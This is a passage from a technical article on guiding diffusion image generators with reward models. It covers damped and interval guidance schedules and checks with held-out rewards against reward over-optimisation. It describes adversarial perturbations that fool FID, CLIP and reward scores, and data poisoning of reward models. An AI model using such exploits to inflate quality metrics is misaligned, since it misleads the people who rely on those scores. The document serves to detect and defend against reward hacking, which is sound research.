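| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
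| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.98 | 8.04 |

The last column matters when raising the scale. Increasing λ tenfold raises the initial weight by less than 50% but increases the weight at t = 0.9 more than eightfold. At high scales, damping therefore concentrates the guidance at the steps where a rough reward is most likely to add texture.

The correction needs no extra computation, but it is exact only if the images follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction, the reward is quadratic, and the sampler adds enough fresh noise that the result no longer depends on the starting point. For real images, Dandapanthula and Boffi treat √v as a setting to tune. Setting it to zero gives a constant weight, and larger values weaken the early guidance more. In a sampler that adds little fresh noise, ordinary guidance may already fall short of its target, and weakening it early on would increase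 the shortfall.

### What the FLUX.1 tests support

Dandapanthula and Boffi compared damped and constant guidance on FLUX.1-dev with 28 sampling steps. With a reward for a bright circle against a dark surround, damping brightened the circle and kept the welder, whom constant guidance had removed. With a reward for blueness, damping made the pictures very blue but kept the artist and the warm candlelight visible. In the fox picture, the sweater and background turned blue while the fur stayed orange.

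Three further examples used ImageReward. One prompt described an archaeologist brushing paper talismans, and only damping produced a natural scene with a visible brush. Another described a dull, washed-out market, but the reward scored the image against a description of a vibrant one. Constant guidance brightened the lamps and left the rest faded, whereas damping improved brightness and colour more evenly. The last prompt described a split scene of a miner's life above and below ground. Constant guidance produced a single dramatic scene, whereas damping kept the split.

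The only evidence for damping on these rewards is example images for a handful of prompts, so it is unclear how often damping helps. The archaeologist is a particularly weak example because the unguided image also looked unnatural or lacked the brush. Damping also reduces the total amount of guidance, which may explain some of the improvement. Comparing damping with a lower constant guidance scale that reaches the same reward could separate these effects.

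The examples also provide little evidence about adversarial drift. Blueness and brightness are simple formulas with no hidden weaknesses, and the failures under ImageReward were mostly missing objects or an ignored instruction. No description mentions the fine grain that appears when an optimiser exploits a preference network. The tests support damping as a reasonable remedy for excessive guidance, but they don't show that it protects against a rough reward.

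### Combining damping with a cut-off

The arguments for and against strong late guidance make different assumptions about the reward. Damping assumes that the reward is right about finished images and weakens guidance while the finished image is still uncertain. Late guidance therefore keeps nearly its full weight, because little uncertainty is left. A cut-off for late guidance is useful when the reward's gradient is itself unreliable, because a rough reward network stays rough even when the image is nearly determined.

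A sampler can therefore apply the damped weight at first and set it to zero below a chosen noise level. With λ = v = 1 and a cut-off at t = 0.8, the weight would rise from 0.33 to 0.89 and then drop to zero. In the Gaussian model, a texture shift made just before the cut-off would shrink to about 5% of its size, because the denoiser still runs over the last fifth of the noise range.

This schedule is a proposal based on the two arguments, and it needs testing with each reward. The cut-off also limits rewards meant to improve small lettering or skin texture, because much of the legitimate improvement happens in the late steps. It limits a reward for composition less, because the layout has already settled by then.

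### Evidence from guiding only some steps

There is little direct evidence on which interval is best. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied the gradient of an image reward in separate noise ranges, matched the runs for reward, and asked people to judge the results. Several papers restrict guidance to certain steps, but the interval usually came from reasoning or tuning.

*Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025) combines reward gradients with selection among four parallel samples. For the LAION aesthetic predictor, the method starts adding gradients when 60% of the noise schedule remains, to preserve the image's structure. For PickScore, it adds them throughout, because complex prompts may require structural changes. These choices suit the two rewards, but the paper doesn't compare them with other gradient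 windows.

Methods are hard to compare when they guide different parts of the schedule. Goyal and colleagues ran two older methods, MPGD and FreeDoM, only while between 70% and 30% of the schedule remained, but their own method continued to guide after that. Its aesthetic score was 1.61 times the unguided score, compared with 1.15 times for MPGD and 1.27 times for FreeDoM. Some of that lead may come from the extra late guidance, but the methods also used different samplers and numbers of steps, so the figures can't show whether it does.

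*Off-Manifold Refinement* (2026) guides a video generator only at intermediate noise levels. The paper argues that gradients at high noise levels mostly reflect noise and autoencoder errors, and that corrections near the end of sampling can change little. It chose the range of noise levels with a coarse sweep on separate calibration data, then kept it fixed for all test prompts. This avoids tuning the range on the test prompts, but it doesn't show how much worse other ranges would have performed.

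Some objectives benefit from early guidance even though the image is still noisy. *TextGuider* (2025) improves the lettering in generated images by guiding the generator's attention, which controls where each word of the prompt takes effect. Guiding 10 of the 100 sampling steps was enough to beat an existing method for rendering text. Guiding 50 to 75 steps constrained the image too much and made the lettering less accurate, so the paper uses 25 by default. Guiding more steps also applied more guidance in total, and a lower strength could offset some of the damage. This objective doesn't depend on a reward network that scores blurred images, so a preference reward might not work as well at the same steps.

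Early guidance can also fail because the sampler erases it. *Frame Guidance* (2025) steers selected frames of a video and finds that early changes influence neighbouring frames more than later changes do. But many guidance methods add fresh noise after each gradient update, and at early steps this noise can erase the change. The paper therefore uses deterministic updates early and adds noise only later, when it helps to reduce accumulated errors. Updates with fresh noise at early steps failed to produce the intended layout.

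Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights instead of steering a single run. In *Explore or Converge?*, they apply a preference reward only in the middle stage of denoising. They argue that early states are too noisy to relate to the final reward, and that late optimisation mainly amplifies details. They report an average improvement of about 26.7% in reward scores, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the middle window because they also trained the early and late stages, with different objectives.

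Researchers have experimented more with which steps to guide in classifier-free guidance. Pokle, Doucet and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules*, mention several hand-designed schedules, including one that limits guidance to an interval, and note that they need tuning for each model and application. But classifier-free guidance has no separate reward network whose errors it could exploit, so the interval that works best for it may work poorly for a reward gradient.

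### Running an interval ablation

*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) divides sampling into high-, middle- and low-noise ranges and applies classifier-free guidance in only one range at a time. High-noise guidance changed the layout most, middle-noise guidance moved the content toward the prompt with less disruption, and low-noise guidance mainly changed local details. A reward ablation can use the same design, applying the reward gradient in only one of the three ranges at a time.

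Ranges of denoising steps are better defined by noise level than by step number, because samplers distribute their steps differently. For a flow model, a workable division is a noise weight of 1 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.3, and 0.3 to 0. Switching guidance on or off in each range gives eight combinations, including an unguided run and a fully guided one. The combinations with two guided ranges are worth running because late guidance may behave differently when early guidance has already changed the composition.

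Every combination should use the same prompts and starting noise. Each should also be tested at several guidance scales, because at a single scale the fully guided run receives more guidance than the others. Seven guided combinations at three scales, plus the unguided run, make 22 settings. At 100 images each, that is 2,200 images, about three times as many as the scale sweep needs.

Settings are best compared when they reach a similar average target reward. For each setting, people choose between guided images and their unguided counterparts. It also helps to measure how much of the change made by guidance is coarse and how much is fine detail. Shrinking both images of a pair to an eighth of their width and height, then enlarging them again, leaves only the coarse structure. The difference between the enlarged versions is the coarse change, and the rest of the difference between the originals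 is fine detail.

Suppose guidance in the low-noise range raises the reward almost entirely through fine detail, and people see no improvement. If turning off guidance in that range during a fully guided run also leaves their preference unchanged, guidance can stop earlier. If their preference falls, late guidance was contributing something they value, and weakening it may be better than removing it.

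If guidance at the high-noise steps barely changes the output, the reward may give no useful gradient on blurred estimates, or fresh noise from the sampler may have erased the changes. Before discarding early guidance, repeating the run with a deterministic sampler, alongside a matching unguided run, helps to separate these explanations.

Once a range of steps looks promising, comparing it with a damped version at the same average reward can show whether damping helps. The chosen schedule then needs testing on new prompts and a separate check of its guidance scale. Guiding fewer steps usually requires stronger guidance at each one to reach the same reward, and stronger guidance can bring back the damage that the shorter range was meant to prevent.

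## Testing the result with held-out rewards

A held-out reward scores the finished images but is not used for steering or tuning. The sampler never follows its gradient, so a pattern that exploits the target reward is less likely to raise the held-out reward too. The check costs much less than human ratings, so it suits a sweep over many settings. How much it can reveal depends on which held-out reward and comparison images are used.

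### Proxy and gold rewards

The reasoning behind the test comes from research on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied how a model's answers change as optimisation raises an imperfect reward. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and called its score the "gold" reward. They used this model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded both scores.

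The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in the gold score roughly followed

d · (α − β · d)

where d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and has vanished by d = α/β, twice as far out. Someone who watched only the proxy would pass the peak without noticing.

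In the image test, the target reward corresponds loosely to the proxy, and the held-out reward to the gold reward. The gold reward was correct by construction, because the proxies were trained on its labels, whereas a held-out image reward is another imperfect model of human taste. A fall in the held-out reward is therefore a warning, but a rise is weaker evidence of improvement. Li and colleagues came closer to the original design by training their predictor on the outputs of their randomly weighted network. Gao and colleagues also worked with text, which gradients can't adjust directly as they can pixels, so the rise and fall they found may take a different shape under reward guidance.

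### The procedure

The images from a scale sweep can be reused here, so the test may need no new guided images.

1. Choose the rewards in advance: the target, one held-out reward for choosing settings, and at least one other held-out reward for the final report.
2. Use the same prompts and seeds as the scale sweep (25 prompts with four seeds each).
3. Generate every image without guidance and at each guidance scale, from the same starting noise. If the sampler adds fresh noise along the way, fix that too.
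4. Score all the images with every reward, using the same file format throughout. JPEG compression can erase some of the fine patterns the test is looking for.
5. Express each change in units of the reward's ordinary spread.
6. Plot the held-out change against the target change, with one point per guidance scale and one curve per held-out reward.

The fifth step is needed because the rewards use very different scales. An aesthetic score is typically around 5, while a PickScore is around 0.2. A common unit is

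Δ = (mean guided score − mean unguided score) / standard deviation of unguided scores

so that Δ = 1 means the average guided image scores as high as an unguided image one standard deviation above average. The standard deviation should ideally come from images of the same prompt, because differences between prompts inflate it.

Because images from the same prompt are not independent, it is safer to average the four differences for each prompt and treat the 25 averages as the data. Their standard deviation divided by 5 is the standard error of the mean change.

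Plotting the held-out reward against the target reward allows comparisons between methods, as it did with human preference. If the held-out reward rises and then falls, the peak shows how much target reward the sampler can add before the held-out reward starts to fall.

A held-out reward stops being held out once it influences a choice. Suppose seven guidance scales are equally good and the measured average at each has an independent error of 0.1 standard deviations. The highest-scoring scale will then overstate its true average by about 0.13 standard deviations on average. Repeated tuning does more harm because it gradually selects for the held-out reward's errors. Early stopping, filtering out bad images and picking the best seed all count as tuning if they use that reward. The final score should therefore come from new prompts and a reward that none of these decisions used.

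### How independent the held-out reward is

Two rewards with the same backbone can share adversarial directions. Suppose the target reward is w · e and the held-out reward is v · e, where e is the image's CLIP vector and w and v have length 1. A meaningless pixel pattern that moves e a distance D along w raises the target by D and the held-out reward by D times the cosine of the angle between w and v. If that cosine is 0.3 and the two rewards have the same standard deviation, a pattern that raises the target by 5 standard deviations raises the held-out reward by 1.5 standard deviations, although the picture looks no better.

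Real pairs of rewards are usually less closely related than this. PickScore and HPSv2 use a larger CLIP model than the LAION aesthetic predictor does, and training on human choices changed their weights. But GLIDE's inflated CLIP scores carried over to a CLIP model that had not guided the sampling, so a CLIP-based preference score is a weak check on a CLIP-based aesthetic score, even when their weights differ.

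A held-out reward can also share the guiding reward's biases if both were trained on similar data. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were all trained on people's choices among generated images, so all three may favor polished pictures. Using one of them to test images guided by another could miss this bias, even if the two networks had nothing in common.

The test is too lenient when the held-out reward is closely related to the guiding reward, because the held-out reward may rise only because of what the two share. If it falls or stays flat despite that similarity, the result is even more concerning.

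| Target reward | Weak check | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | PickScore, HPSv2 | ImageReward |
| PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
| HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward |
| CLIP similarity | another CLIP model, PickScore, HPSv2 | ImageReward |
| ImageReward | another reward built on BLIP | PickScore or HPSv2 |
| ImageNet classifier | a similar classifier trained on the same photographs | CLIP, choosing among the class names |

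To measure the dependence between a held-out reward and the target reward directly, one can change the pixels of some unguided images along the target's gradient, by no more than one or two brightness levels each, until the target rises by one standard deviation. If the changes are invisible, a good held-out reward should barely change. If it rises by, say, half a standard deviation, it shares adversarial directions with the target and is not a reliable way to detect them. A held-out reward that passes this test could still share other weaknesses with the target, because a guided sampler can produce patterns that this simple attack does not.

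### A worked example

*Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (Yeh, Lee and Chen, 2024) compares Demon, a sampler that uses no reward gradients, with methods that do use them. At each denoising step, Demon draws a set of random noises, works out the finished image each would lead to, and scores those images. It then merges the noises into one, giving positive weights to those that led to above-average scores and negative weights to the rest. The version in the table below is called Tanh, after the function that sets the weights. DOODL, one of the gradient methods, is related to direct noise optimisation and follows the reward's gradient back through the whole generation.

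Without any optimisation, Stable Diffusion v1.4 had a mean aesthetic score of 5.34 ± 0.56, an ImageReward of 0.00 ± 0.95, a PickScore of 0.202 ± 0.008 and an HPSv2 score of 0.216 ± 0.036, where the spreads appear to be standard deviations over images. When DOODL optimised the aesthetic score, its mean rose to 5.59, a gain of (5.59 − 5.34)/0.56, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Mean ImageReward fell to −0.68 and mean PickScore to 0.197, while the mean HPSv2 score rose to 0.221. Measured in standard deviations, the drops in ImageReward and PickScore were nearly equal, at 0.7 and 0.6, although the raw drops were 0.68 and 0.005.

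The same conversion for the other runs gives:

| Method and target | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOODL, aesthetic score | +0.4 (target) | −0.7 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Tanh, aesthetic score | +3.6 (target) | 0.0 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| DOODL, PickScore | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 (target) | +0.1 |
| Tanh, PickScore | +1.4 | +1.5 | +5.4 (target) | +2.7 |
| Universal Guidance, CLIP similarity | −2.2 | −1.9 | −1.4 | −1.2 |

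DOODL raised the aesthetic score slightly and lowered two of the three held-out rewards by more. Raising the aesthetic score did not require these losses, since Tanh raised it eight times as much without lowering any of the held-out rewards. Rounding makes the smaller entries less precise. For example, PickScore is given to only three decimals, so its fall of 0.6 could be anything from about 0.5 to 0.8.

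Yeh and colleagues suggest that Demon resists reward hacking because it does not use backpropagation. That is plausible, but Demon and DOODL differ in more than their use of gradients. DOODL also barely changed its target reward in either run, so the comparison does not show how held-out rewards behave when a gradient method succeeds.

Universal Guidance is the only method in the table that adds a reward's gradient at each denoising step. With this method, all four held-out rewards fell by more than one standard deviation, including the three built on CLIP. This would be strong evidence against the sampler if the CLIP similarity it targeted had risen, but the comparison does not include that score. Poor settings could have damaged the images without raising the similarity.

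### Direct noise optimisation with and without a penalty

In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) ran the held-out test on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 1,000 random seeds. They optimised one of three rewards (the aesthetic score, HPSv2 or PickScore) and tracked the other two. Each run started from Gaussian noise and adjusted both the starting noise and the noise added at each of the 50 denoising steps.

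They repeated the runs with a penalty on improbable noise. The diffusion network was trained only with Gaussian noise, so noise with an unusual structure can make it produce images unlike any it would normally generate. To compute the penalty, they split the noise into short pieces and checked whether the pieces' average and covariance were close to those of Gaussian noise, then shuffled the entries and checked again.

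When the aesthetic score was the target, HPSv2 and PickScore declined unless the penalty was applied. The penalty did not significantly affect how quickly the aesthetic score rose, so the decline is unlikely to have been a necessary result of making the pictures more attractive. The effect was weaker than in the tests with brightness and darkness as rewards, where the target contradicted the prompt.

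All three rewards use CLIP, so the decline in held-out scores without the penalty is more informative than the stable scores with it. Using a different model, Ye, Duan and colleagues saw grain develop under direct noise optimisation for PickScore even with such a penalty. Stable held-out scores therefore don't guarantee that the images are free of adversarial patterns.

### Results for methods with the same target

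Kim, Gouk and Hospedales took a different route to the same problem. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, leave the noise alone and optimise the vector that stands for an empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. They expect changes to this vector to alter the content of an image instead of adding meaningless texture. Their comparison on Stable Diffusion v1.5, with PickScore as the target, also covers direct noise optimisation and a method called DAS:

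| Method | PickScore (target) | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.218 | 0.339 | 0.279 | 5.232 |
| Direct noise optimisation | 0.289 | 0.396 | 0.290 | 5.075 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 0.871 | 0.289 | 5.382 |
| Null-text optimisation | 0.315 | 0.946 | 0.294 | 5.431 |

The HPSv2 column shows the risk of checking with a related reward. Direct noise optimisation and DAS have almost the same HPSv2 score, but their scores on ImageReward, which has a different backbone, are far apart. Direct noise optimisation raised PickScore substantially but ImageReward very little.

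The table gives no spreads, but PickScore gains can still be interpreted, because the difference between two images' scores, multiplied by 100, is the log-odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring image. Tang and colleagues report that ten minutes of best-of-n raised PickScore by 0.98 on this scale, which corresponds to a preference of about 73%. That is close to the 71.4% that Kirstain and colleagues observed for best-of-n in a different experiment. The gain of 7.1 from direct noise optimisation would correspond to an implausible preference above 99.9%, and the gain of 9.7 from null-text optimisation is even less plausible. So part of null-text optimisation's gain in the target reward is probably spurious too, even though its held-out scores are the highest in the table.

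Sixteen people also ranked images from the three optimised methods in a blind test with 800 evaluations. Null-text optimisation came first 42.2% of the time, direct noise optimisation 30.9% and DAS 26.9%. Null-text optimisation also did best on the held-out rewards, but DAS scored higher than direct noise optimisation on the aesthetic score and much higher on ImageReward, the reverse of their order in the human test.

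A separate experiment, with HPSv2 as the target, compares settings of the penalty that keeps the null-text method close to the original model. Two settings reached nearly the same HPSv2 score, 0.339 and 0.340, but their ImageReward was 0.787 with the stronger penalty and 0.303 with the weaker one, compared with 0.332 for the unguided model. Because the HPSv2 scores are nearly equal, the difference in ImageReward can't come from one setting having raised the target score more. However, Kim, Gouk and Hospedales justify their default settings partly by how well they preserve other rewards, including ImageReward, so the ImageReward scores they report may be slightly flattering.

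*Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) introduces DAS, which generates several candidates in parallel and nudges each along the reward's gradient. At each step, DAS gives more weight to candidates that have a high predicted reward and whose latest move was also likely under the unguided model, and it resamples according to those weights. Like reward damping, DAS weakens the reward during the early steps; the paper calls this tempering.

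When DAS targeted the aesthetic score and ImageReward was held out, it scored low on ImageReward without tempering, even with 32 candidates. With tempering, 4 or 8 candidates were enough for high scores on both. DAS uses reward gradients throughout, so following a gradient doesn't in itself make held-out scores fall.

Kim, Kim and Park also tested a harder setting in which the optimiser could query the aesthetic predictor only 1,024 times and had to learn an approximation of it. A version of DAS reached an aesthetic score of 6.77, with held-out scores of 1.25 on ImageReward and 0.28 on HPSv2. The corresponding version of SEIKO, a method that retrains the diffusion model's weights, reached a slightly higher aesthetic score of 6.88 but scored lower on both held-out rewards, with −0.31 on ImageReward and 0.25 on HPSv2.

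Ordinary step-by-step guidance tends to fail differently in these comparisons, by not raising the target reward much. Kim, Kim and Park found that three such methods, DPS, FreeDoM and MPGD, kept good held-out scores but raised the target little. DPS also gained little in the null-text study, which includes it in a plot but not in the tables. Tang and colleagues tested LGD, whose aesthetic scores of 5.340 and 5.224 were below the 5.367 obtained without guidance.

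Good held-out scores mean little when the target reward has hardly changed, because the images have hardly changed either. The null-text study ran its competitors at their published settings, so a higher guidance scale might have raised their target rewards and also done more damage. Testing a range of scales would show whether it does, but none of these papers reports held-out scores for step-by-step guidance across such a range.

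### Reading the four outcomes

If the target and an independent held-out reward both rise, at least part of the gain is probably real. In Tanh's run on PickScore, for example, the held-out ImageReward rose by 1.5 standard deviations. However, a bias shared by the two rewards can also raise both. The target nearly always rises more than the held-out reward, because the optimiser also selects for the target's errors.

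A flat held-out reward is harder to interpret. The gain in the target reward may come from adversarial patterns or from a bias that the held-out reward doesn't share. It may also be a real improvement that the held-out reward doesn't measure. For instance, guiding samples toward the right breed of dog need not raise an aesthetic score. It helps to check beforehand whether the held-out reward responds to the intended improvement, by scoring a few unguided images that have the desired property and a few that lack it.

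When the held-out reward falls, guidance has damaged something that reward measures, but the cause may not be adversarial. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales used direct noise optimisation to make JPEG files smaller. The average size fell from 81.5 to 30.1 kilobytes, while the aesthetic score fell from 5.24 to 3.99 and ImageReward from 0.34 to −1.54. Plain pictures compress well, so this target conflicts with attractive, detailed images even if the reward has no hidden weakness. If the held-out reward rises before it falls as the guidance scale increases, a scale near the peak is a sensible choice. If it falls from the lowest scale onward, the reward or the way its gradient enters the sampler needs to change.

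Held-out rewards can also disagree with each other. In Tanh's run on the aesthetic score, PickScore and HPSv2 rose by 1.1 standard deviations while ImageReward did not move. The images may have become prettier without matching their prompts any better, since the aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt. PickScore and HPSv2 might also share adversarial directions with the target, because all three use CLIP, but this is less likely because Tanh follows no reward gradient. ImageReward's spread grew from 0.95 to 1.24, so its average may be unchanged because gains on some prompts offset losses on others. Looking at the images with the largest losses is more useful here than averaging the three rewards.

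### Best-of-n images with the same target score

Comparing guided images with average unguided ones mixes the effect of a higher target reward with the effect of using gradients to reach it. Best-of-n images can separate the two because they are selected for high target reward from the unguided model's samples, without using reward gradients.

To build this control, generate many unguided images for each prompt and score them with the target reward. For each guided image, keep the unguided image of the same prompt whose target score is closest. Then score both groups with the held-out rewards. The total change splits into two parts:

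guided − unguided = (matched − unguided) + (guided − matched)

The first bracket is the change in held-out reward that normally accompanies this increase in target reward. The second is the change caused by using the gradient to reach that target score. Suppose guidance raises the target reward by 1.5 standard deviations and the held-out reward by 0.1. If the matched images score 0.6 above average on the held-out reward, the gradient has lowered the held-out reward by 0.5 standard deviations relative to those images, even though the overall change is positive.

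The control works because selection reproduces a reward's biases but adds no new patterns. If the target favours saturated colour, both groups will tend to be saturated, and the bias largely cancels in the second bracket. Selection can make any kind of image at most n times as common, so with n = 100, an artifact that appears in one unguided image in a million would appear in at most one selected image in 10,000.

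A negative second bracket doesn't prove adversarial drift, because overshoot and errors in the sampler also occur only in the guided images. The bracket can even be positive if guidance improves something the target doesn't measure.

The control's main limitation is that best-of-n sampling doesn't raise the target score as far as strong optimisation does. If target scores for images from the same prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 10 images scores on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 scores 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 scores 3.2 above. Tang and colleagues reached an aesthetic score of 8.59 with direct noise optimisation, but only 6.53 with ten minutes of best-of-n sampling. Yeh and colleagues similarly found a ceiling of about 6.5 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 after more than 800 reward queries.

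Matching is therefore practical mainly at low and moderate guidance scales. Generating 100 unguided images for each of 25 prompts, or 2,500 in total, takes about 1.4 hours at the 2 seconds per image that Tang and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion v1.5. Guided images with a higher target score than every unguided image for the same prompt should be counted separately, because they have no unguided match with an equal target score.

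A valid best-of-n control requires selecting images by the target reward alone and then reporting every other reward for those same images. Published best-of-n figures can't replace this control. The best-of-n row in the Demon comparison seems to come from selecting a different image for each reward, so its high ImageReward and aesthetic scores may belong to different images.

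## What held-out rewards miss, and what else to check

A held-out reward can rise even though guidance has damaged the images, because it may not respond to that kind of damage. It can also fall only because the images no longer match its biases. Both errors appear in studies of image models trained with reinforcement learning.

### Structural faults that common rewards overlook

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Hong, Kao and colleagues, reports a fault of this kind. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image token by token instead of by denoising, on four rewards: HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, ORM (a vision-language model that checks whether an image matches its prompt), and HPSv2 combined with Grounding DINO. Under every reward, the trained model produced distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged objects, such as a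 human body with a bear's head.

To test whether existing rewards penalise such faults, they collected 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but people had labelled one free of artifacts and the other flawed. A reward earned one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
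|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward, their own detector | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Guessing would give 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.035. HPSv2 did no better than that, and the aesthetic predictor did slightly worse. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. Someone who steers with the aesthetic predictor and checks with HPSv2 could see both scores rise on images full of such faults. ImageReward did clearly better than guessing, so rewards differ in how well they detect these faults.

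As with other training studies, the blind spots also apply to guidance, but the fault rates don't, because Janus-Pro has no denoiser to remove errors and reinforcement learning uses only the reward's value, not its gradient with respect to the pixels. The rewards may also have done little to cause the faults. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, rated the smaller Janus-Pro's realism at 0.36 before training and between 0.41 and 0.48 after training on each of the four rewards. Either the untrained model already made such errors often, or GPT-4o misses them too. The pairs also contain visible structural faults, so they don't show how these rewards respond to faint grain.

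ArtifactReward scores an image by prompting the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a question about whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is p_no / (p_yes + p_no), where p_yes and p_no are the model's probabilities of answering yes and no. Hong and colleagues tuned the question's wording on about 200 labelled images automatically, by repeatedly collecting the model's mistakes, rewriting the question and keeping the best versions. The final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles. If the tuning images overlap with the 202 pairs, the reported 0.80 overstates the reward's accuracy on new images.

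### When a fall is a false alarm

In the same experiments, training on Grounding DINO or ORM lowered HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, while training on HPSv2 lowered the measures of prompt match. Hong and colleagues treat this as a direct sign of reward hacking. But HPSv2 gives higher scores to vivid colours and striking backgrounds, while the other two rewards led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Guiding a sampler toward the right number of objects could therefore lower HPSv2 just by making backgrounds plainer, which is not a defect in a picture of two cups. Some of the loss was real, however, since the plainer images were also less realistic and less varied.

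A better picture can have a lower score. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pictures from the image generator Qwen-Image as examples of high quality and found that existing reward models gave many of them low scores.

If matched best-of-n images lose as much held-out score as the guided ones, the gradient did not cause the drop. Sorting some unguided images by the suspected cause also helps. If those with plain backgrounds score half a standard deviation below the rest, plain backgrounds alone may explain a drop of that size.

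### Attacks on FID and the Inception Score

FID and the Inception Score can't settle a disagreement between rewards, because both depend on an image classifier. FID summarises each set of images by the mean μ and covariance Σ of their features in the Inception network, then computes

FID = ‖μ_R − μ_G‖² + Tr(Σ_R + Σ_G − 2(Σ_R Σ_G)^½)

where R stands for real images, G for generated ones, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Ho and Salimans had asked whether classifier guidance could exploit this dependence. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, showed how far a deliberate attack can go.

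In one experiment, each pixel value of ImageNet photographs was changed by at most 0.01, with the changes chosen to move the Inception features furthest. The altered photographs looked the same, but their FID against the originals was 7,929. In another, random noise images were optimised for 100 gradient steps to match each one's features to those of a photograph. The results still looked like noise, yet their FID was 1.05, lower than the best guided samplers achieve. A separate set of noise images, optimised for confident and varied class predictions, reached an Inception Score of 136.8.

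These attacks show that meaningless images can get a good FID. They don't show that guidance produces such images, because the attacks followed Inception's gradient, whereas a guided sampler follows the gradient of its reward.

To make the measure harder to fool, Alfarra and colleagues replaced Inception with a version trained to withstand adversarial examples. They call the result R-FID. Under the same attack on the photographs, the more robust of two versions gave 4.5 instead of 7,929. The raw numbers exaggerate the improvement, because the two networks' features have different scales. Ordinary damage to the photographs gives a better comparison:

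| Change to ImageNet photographs | R-FID, more robust version |
|---|---|
| Attack, at most 0.01 per pixel value | 4.5 |
| Mild blur (standard deviation 1) | 15.5 |
| Strong blur (standard deviation 4) | 89.1 |
| Strong random noise (standard deviation 0.4) | 198.3 |
| Attack, at most 0.03 per pixel value | 264.6 |

The weaker attack had less effect than a mild blur. The stronger one had more effect than strong random noise, though it was still only 0.03 per pixel value. R-FID is more resistant to these attacks than FID, but not immune. It also needs large sets of images, so it doesn't suit a sweep with 100 images per setting. No published study appears to have tested it on reward-guided diffusion.

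### Small perturbations and CLIP

Ganz and Elad (2024) ran a similar test on CLIP similarity in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*. They scored a set of pictures, versions of those pictures that the editing system Imagic had changed to match a text, and random noise. They then changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 to raise the scores of the unedited pictures and the noise, and to lower the scores of the edited pictures.

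| Images | CLIP | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by Imagic | 0.3031 | 0.2053 | 0.2016 | 0.1951 |
| Not edited | 0.2740 | 0.3547 | 0.1811 | 0.1866 |
| Noise | 0.2033 | 0.3037 | 0.0905 | 0.0959 |

Standard CLIP scored the attacked noise only slightly higher than the unattacked real edits. Attacking the unedited pictures raised their score by 0.081, almost three times the 0.029 that real editing added. Standard CLIP also gave Imagic's pictures higher scores after Ganz and Elad blended in random noise, up to a noise share of 45%. A rise in CLIP similarity may therefore come from noise even without an attack.

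CLIP-JEM is a version of CLIP trained to withstand small perturbations and to give low scores to images made by following its own gradient from noise. With CLIP-JEM as the scorer, an adversarial attack on unedited pictures raised their scores only about a quarter as much as real editing did. This makes CLIP-JEM a promising held-out check on how well images match their prompts, though the test covered image editing, not guided sampling.

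*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) studies an attacker who puts slightly altered images into a reward model's training data, and finds that the manipulation works when the changes exceed 8/255. It does not measure how much an invisible change to an image can raise its score from a reward model that is already trained. No published test of PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward appears to repeat Ganz and Elad's attack.

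A held-out reward can err in the same direction as the target, even with a different backbone, because reward models often overestimate rewards for images unlike those they were trained on (*Stein Diffusion Guidance*, 2025).

### Blind comparison of pairs

Human comparison is the only check here with direct evidence from guided diffusion. In GLIDE, it showed that the CLIP scores were misleading. The questions evaluators are asked also matter. When Mao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore using a method called Flow-GRPO, the average score rose from 21.70 to 22.82. That increase should correspond to people preferring the new images about 75% of the time, but evaluators rated their image quality below the original model's.

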